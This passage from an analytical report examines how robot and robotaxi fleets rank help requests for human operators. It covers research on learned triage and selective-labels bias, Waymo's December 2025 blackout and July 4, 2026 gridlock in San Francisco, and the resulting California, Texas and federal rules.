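Fleet-DAgger scores robots by a set rule rather than by copying anyone's choices. Hoque and colleagues compared several rules for sending 10 simulated helpers to 100 simulated robots. Their preferred rule puts robots that have already failed first (except during an initial period, when it leaves them out), then uncertain ones, then those at risk of failing. In all three settings, robots completed the most tasks under this rule while they were learning. The researchers then ran the trained robots without further guidance, apart from resets after failures, and counted completed tasks.

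| Rule used during training | Walking humanoid | Four-legged robot | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help only robots that have failed | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| Choose at random | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Uncertain first, then failed | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| Failed, then uncertain, then at risk | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |

Random choice did better than the uncertainty rule in two of the three settings, and better than the preferred rule on the robot hand. Hoque and colleagues matched the amount of help across only some of the rules, so the comparison isn't quite even. Still, the result is a good reason to test any ranking against random choice.

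The preferred rule's risk estimate is trained on recorded failures, so it could flag a robot that an operator would overlook. For the humanoid, the training data contained 376 falls in 19,625 steps. Real fleets would have far fewer examples of serious danger, and the estimate covers only the failures its designers defined, such as a fall or a dropped cube.

With four real robot arms and two people, the preferred rule still did best, but only by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues suspect that uncertainty was a weaker signal in this test because people choose arbitrarily between equally good actions. A robot trained on those choices is uncertain even when it needs no help.

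### Learning when to alert a supervisor

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a program on 134 simulated exploration runs in tunnel-like spaces to decide when a single robot should alert its supervisor. The program also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a person's help would add.

The researchers compared it with a fixed rule that raised an alert if the robot moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or explored no new ground for 10 seconds. Twenty participants each supervised a real four-legged Spot robot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions, while also checking objects the robot had detected.

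| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned program did better with fewer interruptions, even though it had trained only in simulation. But its training rewarded explored area, so a robot heading for a drop would have earned points for covering new ground until it fell.

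Among robots making little progress, the program also raised more alerts where it predicted that help would work. This saves time in exploration. In a robotaxi fleet, a similar rule could send fewer requests from the kinds of scenes operators have handled badly, and those may be the scenes where the car most needs to wait.

### Requests that compete for one person

Scoring each request on its own can't always give the best order. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) proved this in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* for a model in which several AI agents share one human helper. The agents are programs that do office tasks such as purchasing. Each lacks a piece of information, which it can ask the person for or search for itself.

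In their example, task A loses 4 points for each period of delay, and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer alone. Task B loses 1 point per period, and its agent has a 10% chance. Task C loses half a point per period and can't be settled without the person.

| Waiting tasks | Expected cost if the person answers A first | Expected cost if the person answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 |
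| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 |

Swamy and colleagues' method assumes that a robot's score doesn't depend on the other robots, so it can't represent cases where a new task changes the order of the existing ones. Suppose there are two tasks, A and B, and the person should answer A first because it is more urgent. If task C is added, the person should answer B before A, because A will probably resolve itself in the meantime, leaving the person free for C. No fixed scores for A and B can produce both orders.

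Ignoring competition between tasks usually does little harm when the queue is short. With three or four tasks, a policy that did so performed 1.2% worse than the best possible policy on average, though 21% worse in the worst case. Wang and colleagues developed a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. Its average improvement over the simpler policy grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

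A similar trade-off could arise with robotaxis, because Waymo's software resolves most requests before an operator replies. But the model assigns the same penalty to every period of delay. It would be risky to let a dangerous request wait because the software will probably resolve it, since someone could be seriously injured if it doesn't.

### Copying what operators notice

Swamy and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that if an operator's judgment is poor, their method can at best match it. The problem is worse if operators all miss the same problems. Jiang and colleagues' participants mainly intervened when they saw the robot stop, slow down or return to places it had already been. A model trained on such choices would give a high score to a stationary robot and a low one to a robot moving smoothly into danger. The Waymo cars that drove at speed through closed freeway lanes would probably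 have ranked low with such a model.

People also give attention to robots that don't need it. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (2018) models which states worry a supervisor and steers robots away from harmless states that would cause concern. In a user study, this significantly reduced false alarms. The method saves supervisors' attention but doesn't help them notice a dangerous state that looks normal.

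*Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (2018) describes a model that learns to suppress alerts similar to those an operator has dismissed. If a tired operator dismisses a few real warnings, the model may hide the next one. Automatic ranking can also distort its own training data, because once software chooses which robot the operator sees, the log records the software's choices. If a company retrains on that log as if a person had made the choices, it reinforces the ranking's existing errors.

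### New sites, weather and fleet sizes

Swamy and colleagues' model received only a robot's position, direction and health. The scores it learned from one participant's choices were highest near the goal, where the robots' program couldn't finish the task. Those it learned from another participant were highest near the health packs, where the robots moved badly. If someone rearranged the rooms, operators who relied on the same scores would go to the wrong places.

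Improving the robots also causes a distribution shift. Once an update lets them collect health packs reliably, giving high scores to robots near the packs wastes the operator's time. Operators' preferences, and so their choices, may also change as the fleet grows. Swamy and colleagues leave open how to handle this.

Weather can change what a signal means. Suppose a delivery company's operators ignore slow robots because the robots are usually waiting for pedestrians. In the first snow, some robots are slow because their wheels are slipping, but the learned score still places them near the bottom of the queue.

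### Requests that nobody opened

A company could instead train its model on what each request turned out to involve, but it learns this mostly for requests that someone opened. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named this difficulty. The standard example is bail, where a court can learn whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases them.

Suppose a triage layer rates 80 dangerous requests as urgent, and operators open them all. It rates another 10,000 requests as routine, and 20 of those are dangerous. Operators open a random 2% of the routine requests, or 200. On average, the log should then contain 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 of the 20 dangerous requests rated routine.

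| | In reality | In the log, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests rated urgent | 80 | 80 |
| Dangerous requests rated routine | 20 | 0.4 |
| Share of known dangers rated urgent | 80% | 99.5% |

The model misses a fifth of the dangerous requests but looks almost faultless. The chance that the 200 opened requests include none of the 20 it missed is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, and in that case the log shows no mistakes. A clean sample of 200 is weak evidence because, at 95% confidence, it only rules out a danger rate above about 1.5%, or 150 dangerous requests in 10,000.

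Crashes or complaints would reveal some of the missed dangers. But a danger that causes no harm usually leaves no such record, as with the vehicles that passed school buses in Austin before the district checked its cameras.

A common correction weights each opened request by one divided by its chance of being opened. Routine requests have a 2% chance, so each one opened counts as 50. The estimate is right on average, since 0.4 × 50 = 20, but the estimate from any single log is 0, 50, 100 or a higher multiple of 50.

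Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine this correction with one for distribution shift. For a help request, the weight would be

(share of such requests at the new site ÷ share at the old site) × (1 ÷ chance that someone opened it)

In tests on hospital records, their full method estimated a model's error more accurately than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems. The method requires every kind of case to have some chance of being observed, which random audits would provide. It also assumes the recorded data account for why people opened some cases and not others, which a company can't verify from the log alone.

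Standard corrections often fail even with complete data on those reasons, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018). The paper proposes using experts' decisions to fill in missing outcomes where the experts consistently agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) studies this idea for child maltreatment hotlines, where outcomes are known only for calls that staff decide to pursue. In its simulations, combining outcomes with expert agreement worked best in every case but one, which the study calls the method's failure mode. For robots, agreement among operators is weaker evidence if they all see the same camera images and overlook the same kind of danger.

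Without such assumptions, a company can only calculate a range. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes testing a lending model on old decisions. The records showed whether borrowers repaid only for loans that an officer had approved, so when the model approved a loan that the officer had refused, the test had to allow for both repayment and default. *Hidden Tails* (2026) shows that missing outcomes also leave a range of possible values for the risk of the worst cases. For a triage layer with 9,800 unopened requests, that range could be too wide to be useful.

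### How a learned ranking can reverse

Selective labels can also put a ranking in the wrong order. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models on heart traces from emergency patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test. Among tested patients, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770 at predicting who would receive a stent or bypass, where guessing would score 0.5. Among untested patients, they scored 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting major heart events within 30 days. The two outcomes differ, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret, but a score below 0.5 means patients with higher predicted risk tended to have fewer events.

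Doctors usually test a patient with a normal trace only if something else worries them, such as the patient's symptoms. Many of the tested patients with normal traces are therefore ill, and a model whose only input is the traces learns to treat normal ones as a sign of illness.

The same thing could happen in a queue of help requests. In this invented example, the model receives the car's camera footage, while operators also hear from riders who call. The operators open a calm-looking request only if a rider has called.

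| Scene on camera | Requests opened | Dangerous | Requests not opened | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 12 | 10 (83%) | 988 | 2 (0.2%) |
| Confusing | 500 | 25 (5%) | 500 | 25 (5%) |

A model trained on the opened requests learns to associate calm scenes with greater danger, but among the unopened requests, where the company needs the model most, calm scenes are less dangerous than others.

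In Schubert and colleagues' simulations, the reversal happened only when testing was selective and many cases left no sign in the model's data. Weighting patients by their traces alone did not prevent it, but including the doctors' other information in the weights did. A company should therefore record why an operator opened each request. The training target also mattered. Models trained to detect heart attacks still scored 0.680 to 0.709 on untested patients, while one trained on unstable angina, which may not show on a trace, scored 0.310.

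### What the tests measured

The four studies of allocating human help each changed some of the conditions, but none counted dangerous requests that received a low rank.

| Study | What changed | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Swamy and colleagues | Fleet grew from 4 to 12 simulated robots, and from 2 to 3 real ones | Task reward, agreement with a simulated operator |
| Hoque and colleagues | Number of simulated helpers, from 1 to 50 | Completed tasks, failures needing a reset, idle time, reward per unit of human time |
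| Jiang and colleagues | Simulated tunnels to a real outdoor site | Area explored, alerts, recovery time, workload |
| Wang and colleagues | Wrong estimates of search success and of the person's availability | Cost of delays, searches and questions |

Hoque and colleagues' count of failures comes closest, but it doesn't separate failures the ranking missed from those nobody could have prevented. Wang and colleagues' policy performed fairly well with wrong estimates, with results at most 0.74% worse than the optimum on average and 10.3% worse in the worst case. But they kept the penalty for delaying each task correct, so they did not test misjudged urgency.

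Researchers could use a simulator to measure directly how often low-ranked robots come to harm that an operator would have prevented, because they can see what happens to every robot, including those that get no help. They could replay each situation with and without an operator's help. Jiang and colleagues did something similar with 40 situations and found that help added 7.7 m² of explored area on average.

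### The case for learning the ranking

People also miss things when they choose which robot to help. Swamy and colleagues' participants did better when the software chose for them than when they chose for themselves, even though they could see all twelve robots at once when choosing. The software's advantage would probably be greater with 40 robots, if the urgency score still suited a fleet that size.

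Fixed rules can also fail. Jiang and colleagues' rule checked for two symptoms, and fewer than half of its alerts led to useful help. *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* warns that showing only alarms that recur often enough, a common way to reduce false alarms, can hide a real alarm that occurs once. But a fixed rule is easier to inspect, and it works well for a danger that engineers can name in advance. A company could send every detected collision to the front of the queue and use a learned score only to order the other calls.

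## The San Francisco power cut that overwhelmed remote assistance, December 2025

Even a perfect ranking helps little when far more requests arrive than operators can answer. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune. Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city, and many of Waymo's robotaxis sent requests for help at about the same time. Some stayed stopped at junctions while they waited. That afternoon and evening, Waymo cars blocked an ambulance, fire crews and public transit.

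During the power cut, many of the cars requested help, but the answers came too late. Nobody has documented a wrong answer. In most of the earlier cases, the robot never requested help or a person gave a wrong answer.

### A precaution from a smaller fleet

Waymo's cars sometimes ask an operator to confirm that it is safe to cross at a dark traffic light, a precaution the company adopted during its early deployment. In its post about the outage, Waymo wrote that these checks had worked in smaller outages and that it was now refining them "to match our current scale".

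One broken traffic light on an ordinary day produces a few requests for help, and an operator can answer each in seconds. A citywide power cut gives every car in the area the same reason to request help. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger service, that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. That is an average of about eight dark signals per car.

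The timeline below combines Waymo's filing with the city's, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). SFMTA wrote the comments on behalf of itself and the city's emergency managers, fire department and police.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the burning substation and finds a Waymo blocking traffic | City |
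| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts to send cars back to its depots because its own buildings have lost power | Waymo |
| About 3:00 p.m. | 911 dispatchers begin calling Waymo's line for emergency crews | City |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number | Waymo |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff ask Waymo to move a car that has stopped an ambulance | City |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking a fire crew | City |
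| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of problem cars | City |

Waymo wrote that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. The car at the substation may have stopped because of the smoke or the fire engines, so it doesn't strictly contradict this. But emergency crews were already having trouble with Waymo's cars more than two and a half hours before the company's request numbers showed a problem.

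The published figures don't fully explain the overload. If all 7,000 crossings took place in the six hours before Waymo suspended service, there were about 1,170 an hour. Even if every crossing had prompted a request that took a full minute to answer, about 20 operators working without a break could have kept up. Waymo has since reported about 70 operators on duty worldwide, though they also serve other cities.

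The requests presumably bunched up after 5 p.m., and waiting times rise steeply once nearly every operator is busy. Jammed streets would also have produced other kinds of requests, and some of the 70 operators may have lacked the right certificate. Nobody outside the company can tell which of these mattered most, because Waymo has not published the number of requests.

### What the stoppage figures count

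California defines a "stoppage event" as a driverless car stopping for 120 seconds or more and being unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of them in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., almost two for every car that had been there. Since each lasted at least two minutes, the cars were stopped for a combined total of more than 53 hours.

According to Waymo, the car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and staff had to retrieve it after the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 retrievals, which fits that percentage. In its account of a city hearing, SFCTA also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars.

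Waymo cautions that not all of the stops involved dark signals. Its count may include cars that waited at a congested merge or behind another stationary vehicle. The company also argues that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed an operator. These are fair points, and fewer than 1,593 stops were at dark lights, though Waymo does not give the number.

The count also leaves out stops of less than two minutes. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), which represents drivers who compete with Waymo, pointed out in its own filing that these stops can cause long backups when the traffic lights are out. It also cited reports on the news site SFist, based on bystanders' comments, that some Waymos drove through dark junctions without stopping. If those reports are accurate, some cars made the opposite mistake and did not ask for help, and the count would miss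 them too.

The 96% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it counts a car that blocked a street for half an hour as resolved, just like one that drove on after 130 seconds. The city assumed that the retrieved cars had been stopped the longest, but Waymo notes that some of them were parked out of the way of traffic. Whether a car was retrieved is therefore a poor measure of how much harm it did. The length and location of each stop would be a much better measure, but Waymo treats that information as confidential.

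### How a harmless question blocked an ambulance

A robotaxi's request to confirm that it is safe to cross becomes urgent when the car is blocking an ambulance, even though the request sounds like one of the mildest a robotaxi can send.

The fire department's dispatch records list three incidents in which Waymo's cars got in its way. At the substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo to make room for incoming crews. At 5:14 p.m. dispatchers sent an ambulance toward Natoma and 7th Streets, but a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. City staff called Waymo at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when someone would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city's filing does not describe the patient's condition.

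In the third incident, dispatchers sent crews at 5:32 to a working fire near Grant Avenue. The first crew arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo fully blocked Grant Avenue at Sacramento Street and held up another crew.

The city did not record why each of these cars had stopped. The incidents with the ambulance and at the Grant Avenue fire happened in the hour when Waymo's operators were overloaded, so those two cars may well have been waiting for an answer. The car at the substation stopped long before the surge, probably for another reason.

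It is also unknown how Waymo's triage layer rated the requests, or whether it rated them at all. But some ways of scoring urgency would clearly have failed here. A score based on the type of request would have ranked every car at a dark signal equally, and one based on collision risk would have ranked them all near the bottom because they weren't moving. To pick out the car in front of the ambulance, the triage layer would have needed data on what was behind each car.

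Cars that stop in a line create another difficulty. A resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his apartment, and the taxi drivers' filing includes a photograph of at least ten lined up on Broadway. If the first car in a line is waiting for an answer, answering the fourth one achieves nothing. A triage layer that treats each car separately could waste several answers before it reached the one that released the rest. (The photograph may not show this exact problem, since the filing places the cars on a stretch that leads to a stop sign.)

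SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars across the city between 2 p.m. and midnight, up from six on the previous Saturday. About a quarter involved more than one driverless car. In seven incidents, Waymos blocked Muni transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The agency believes these are undercounts because staff put their work ahead of reporting. It recorded at least four incidents in which emergency crews moved driverless cars themselves, while Waymo knew of two. SFMTA also says it can't fully separate the harm done by stranded cars from the harm done by the power cut.

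### The emergency line failed at the same time

Waymo has a telephone line for police, firefighters and dispatchers. A call on this line can correct a bad urgency score, because the caller can see the street or is talking to someone who can. For example, a firefighter behind a stopped car knows that the car has to move, even if its software hasn't detected that.

Between about 3 and 8 p.m., San Francisco's dispatchers called the line 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on it. The city reports that they were on hold for a large majority of that time, though it can't document the exact share. One staff member stayed on the line for 53 minutes. On average, the calls took up half of one dispatcher's time over the five hours, on a day when 911 calls were about 40% above normal.

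During the Grant Avenue fire, dispatchers messaged driverless car companies at 5:32 and 5:37 to tell them to avoid the area. They called Waymo at 5:43 to have the car removed, and a dispatcher was still on hold at 5:53. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

At a hearing on March 2, 2026, Waymo's representatives apologised and told city supervisors that the surge in help requests had delayed both the operators' responses and the answers on the emergency line. They did not explain how the two delays were connected. The same people may have handled both, or the stranded cars may have caused more calls than the line's own staff could take. Either way, the power cut slowed both the ordinary route to an operator and the backup. Callers on the emergency line could give independent evidence of a problem they had seen on the street, but Waymo could not use it until someone answered.

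The line had already failed once that year, so the surge can't be the whole explanation. On June 8, 2025, during another activation of the city's emergency operations center, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. Those calls averaged more than seven minutes, compared with five in December. Five calls are a small sample, but they suggest the line was inadequate even without a blackout.

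Firefighters who can't get through have slower options. According to the city, they first try to direct the car with hand signals. If that fails, they try to reach the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company's representative can't move the car remotely, the company may release it so a firefighter can drive it away. These steps take firefighters away from the emergency they came for.

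### A management failure or a novel event

Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

Waymo called the combination of circumstances a "novel challenge" and blamed the gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage and the number of dark traffic lights. City officials had advised residents to stay home, which supports the claim that the streets would have been in a bad state even without robotaxis.

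Koopman's explanation fits the evidence better. Waymo could not have prevented the gridlock, but it had chosen to make its cars wait for an operator, and it had chosen how many operators to employ. Together, those choices determined how the fleet would behave in a large power cut. San Francisco makes a similar point in its filing about phrases such as "edge cases" and "novel challenges", arguing that widespread power cuts and earthquakes will happen, so companies should plan for them. Waymo wrote the check as a precaution for a small fleet and left it unchanged as the fleet grew, by which time it had become a risk.

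The timeline also gives some support to his proposal to stop earlier. After service is suspended, the cars still have to park or drive home past the same dark lights, and the city received the most reports in the two hours after the suspension. If Waymo had suspended service at 3 p.m., when it was already recalling some cars, the rest could have left before the requests piled up. But people would have had fewer rides on an afternoon when some trains weren't running. Waymo would also have needed to recognise the problem from scattered signs, such as the blocked fire crew and the dispatchers' first calls.

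Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants companies to keep backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to iTiger's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*. Extra operators would have shortened the queue in December, but they would have to be ready within minutes. A company that relies on having few operators has little reason to pay for a reserve unless a regulator requires one.

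### Waymo's remedies and what it declined to disclose

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden jumps in the number of requests about dark traffic signals. A hundred similar requests in ten minutes make a citywide outage obvious, though it would be almost impossible to recognize from any one of them. The alert lets managers act sooner, for example by suspending service, but it does not answer any requests.

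Waymo can also now mark a region as blacked out. Cars there receive this information and request help with dark traffic signals less often. This is probably the most effective of the changes, because it prevents requests and does not depend on how many operators are working.

The change also removes a safety check at the junctions concerned. If operators nearly always replied that it was safe to go, little is lost. If they sometimes stopped a car from pulling out in front of another driver, the change prevents some blocked streets but raises the risk of collision, because a car that misjudges a crossing will no longer request human confirmation. Waymo's filing and post do not report how often an operator's answer changed what a car did, which would show whether the check was worth keeping.

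At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives also described more training for its emergency line staff and what SFCTA called a "triage-type of system for prioritizing operational issues". The system could rank the cars' help requests, calls from emergency crews, or problems across the whole company. If it ranks help requests, that suggests Waymo had no adequate way to rank them in December, but this is a guess based on one line in a summary.

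The representatives declined to tell the supervisors how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many operators Waymo had for each car, or when it would have the capacity to respond faster. The taxi drivers' filing lists other missing information, including how long the delays in answering were and how many cars waited at dark junctions. Without these figures, outsiders can't test whether the remedies would be enough in a longer outage or with a larger fleet.

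### The utilities commission's proceeding

In January 2026, the administrative law judge in the CPUC's open proceeding on rules for robotaxi passenger service added questions about the blackout. Waymo at first claimed its stoppage figures were confidential. A ruling by CPUC (2026) required companies to justify such claims in detail and hand over complete answers under seal. Waymo then voluntarily published the totals but did not give up its claim to confidentiality in other cases.

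A 2024 decision, described in Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements*, requires companies to report stoppage events to the commission. San Francisco can't see the details of Waymo's reports because of confidentiality claims, which it has asked the commission to reject. The city also wants every company to write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, consult local agencies on it and test it with them in exercises. In response to the judge's questions, Waymo said the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the proceeding to address.

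On August 14, 2026, CPUC staff approved an expansion of Waymo's service and an updated passenger safety plan, but left the city's main requests unresolved. According to Electrek (2026), the expansion covers 18 counties, and Waymo had added procedures for riders during disruptions like the December outage. Those procedures protect riders but don't specify how quickly a car must get out of an ambulance's way.

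In September, Matthew Baker, the commissioner in charge of the proceeding, proposed rules on matters such as airports, permit reinstatement and vehicles built without driver controls (Baker, 2026, *Track 1A Decision*). His proposal has no section on the blackout or on emergency plans, and it has no legal force unless the commission votes for it.

### What California and Texas now require

California's strictest rules on answering emergency crews took effect on July 1, 2026, though the legislature had passed them before the blackout. The law, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires a company to answer its emergency line within 30 seconds. The person who answers must have "situational awareness" of all the company's driverless cars on public roads and be able to immobilise a car, let an emergency official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

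The same 30-second limit applies to calls made through a voice device on the car. Emergency officials can also message a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must relay this to its fleet within two minutes. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that cars already inside must leave. The department can restrict a company's fleet size, area or speed when public safety requires it.

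Under these rules, Waymo would have had to answer the 5:43 call about Grant Avenue before 5:44 and direct its fleet away from the fire by 5:34. But the law sets no deadline for a car to move, and an instruction to leave does little for a car that is waiting for an operator at a dark junction. SB 1246, a California bill, would require companies to clear an obstruction within five minutes if the car can drive, and within 30 minutes if it needs staff on site or a tow truck.

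The law also requires companies to continuously monitor every car's status. This could help with silent failures, but only if the company learns the status from something other than the car's own software.

Since July 1, California police have also been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman said that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a big company, though he sees some merit in the argument that keeping a tally of violations is enough.

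Texas requires much less. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, a company that runs driverless cars commercially must hold a state authorisation and file a plan for emergency crews. TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* gives May 28, 2026 as the start of enforcement.

| | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the company | A person must answer within 30 seconds | The plan must explain how to contact a specialist who is available while the car operates; no time limit |
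| Moving a car | The person who answers must be able to move it, immobilise it or release it to an official | The plan must explain how to remove and tow it safely |
| Clearing an area | The company must direct its fleet within two minutes | No requirement |
| When the state can act | The DMV can restrict operations when public safety requires it | Unsafe operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to |

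The last row matters most for blocked emergency crews. TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026) tells police that the department may act only if a car operates in a way that could cause serious injury. A 40-minute ambulance delay might meet that standard if the patient was badly hurt, but a blocked bus would not. Before the department suspends an authorisation for unsafe driving, it must give the company notice and a reasonable period to fix the problem, but it can suspend one immediately if the company fails to update its paperwork.

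### NHTSA's letter of July 2026

On July 8, 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to driverless-car developers that it had found a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews in recent months. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, described cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. He rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases.

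The letter creates no new rule. NHTSA asked developers to put their resources into the problem immediately, promised to schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions, and warned that it would use its enforcement powers against those that did not address significant safety concerns. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) notes that the agency named no companies or incidents. Outsiders therefore can't check how large the pattern is or whether the San Francisco cases are part of it.

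Morrison called the inability to detect and respond to such scenes a "functional insufficiency", a term engineers use when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough. The term describes the Waymos that drove into road works quite well but fits the blackout less well, because better detection would not have helped a car that had recognised a dark signal and was waiting for a person to reply.

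The letter does not mention remote assistance, although Markey (2026) had urged NHTSA in March to investigate it. A developer could therefore answer the agency's complaint by teaching its cars to recognise flares and fire engines, without hiring more operators or changing the order in which requests reach them.

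## Stranded vehicles and the danger that grows while a request waits

More than 100,000 people came to the north of San Francisco on July 4, 2026, to watch fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. The resulting traffic jam trapped dozens of Waymo's robotaxis, and some ran out of battery and blocked the road until someone towed them. Slow answers to requests for help were the main problem in the power cut of December 2025, but on July 4 the cars' batteries also drained as they stood still. A request that deserved a low urgency score early in the evening could therefore have deserved a very high one a few hours later.

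### How many cars stopped, and for how long

Waymo confirmed that some cars ran out of charge while idling. According to KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026), it declined to say how many cars had trouble or how many its staff had to move. Outsiders have only partial counts. According to a KQED photo caption, more than 30 Waymos blocked the only parking area for the show for hours. In ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), a witness says he saw about 20 get stuck. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) describes a long line of stalled cars on Edie Road, a connecting road in the Presidio, the park at the southern end of the bridge.

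These counts may overlap, so the evidence supports only a rough figure of "dozens", which Axios also uses. The number of dead batteries could be much smaller.

The reported times are even less precise. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that people saw cars stand still for as long as 20 minutes, and that staff and city crews took several hours to clear them. The article relies partly on social media posts. It also says that a Waymo with a passenger caught fire after driving over a firework, whereas ABC7 San Francisco reports that only an empty one did.

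The cars made the jam worse but probably didn't cause it. Barmann reports that by 9 p.m., 66% of Uber's drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 mph or less. Uber called this twice as bad as on a busy air show Saturday the previous October. Uber, which competes with Waymo, sent these figures to city supervisors in an email that blamed Waymo, but the figures measure only how slow the traffic was. Viktoriya Wise, who runs the streets division of the city's transport agency, told KQED that the transport system could not handle so many people. Still, Uber is right that a few obstructions matter a great deal where there are few ways out.

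### What Waymo knew and what the mayor asked for

Waymo has not said when it learned that its cars were in trouble, but it had some warning. Mayor Daniel Lurie told people before the event to expect delays in leaving. He later wrote that Waymos were struggling with the traffic and crowds before the fireworks began, and that by the end of the show they were stuck in traffic lanes.

Each car's software must also have had a reading of the car's battery level, which Waymo could presumably see while the car was connected. Some cars may have lost their connection, since ABC7 San Francisco reports that many people in the area had no phone service. Koopman told the broadcaster that a car without communications can't get help. Even with a connection, he said, a few dozen operators could not free 100 cars stuck at once.

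Nobody has documented whether the cars sent requests for help. A car in a jam has little reason to send one, because its software can detect that the car in front isn't moving. Some may have sent no request until their batteries were nearly flat, and others may have sent one and waited.

On July 15 or 16 (reports differ), San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary, Toks Omishakin. He wanted robotaxi companies to prove through tests and exercises, before they launch or expand a service, that they can handle major events. They would have to show that they can quickly remove disabled cars from traffic lanes, reroute their service in an emergency and share live data with local agencies, according to Alvarez (2026), in *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie calls for tougher robotaxi rules*.

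ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) adds that Lurie asked for a working override because "reports indicated that public safety manual overrides did not work as designed". If those reports are accurate, the failure was serious. California's requirement that a company be able to release a car to an emergency official had taken effect only three days earlier. Lurie did not give details, and Waymo's quoted reply doesn't address the overrides. The company said it had successfully supported other large events, including World Cup matches. That is some evidence in its favor, but those events may not have left its cars in a park with so few exits.

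The state regulates driverless cars, so Lurie can only ask it to act. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) notes that he has little authority over them even in his own city. Rafael Mandelman, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, wants state regulators to consider banning Waymos from the streets during major events. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that such a ban might work for a short time but not permanently, because people like hospital technicians still have to get to work.

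Lurie's proposed exercises would be most useful if they included the control room. A company could send its operators 100 simulated requests in ten minutes and measure how long the last one waits, which would be easier than assembling 100,000 spectators for a test.

### The delivery robot on the railway tracks

On January 15, 2026, a passenger train in Miami destroyed a delivery robot that had stopped on a level crossing. Guillermo Dapelo, who filmed the collision, estimated that the robot had been there for about 15 minutes, according to FOX Business' *SEE IT* (2026). Other outlets that give this figure, such as FOX 7 Austin, took it from him. Dapelo also said that a nearby Uber Eats driver had contacted the robot's owner, Coco Robotics, to report where it was, and that the train came within minutes.

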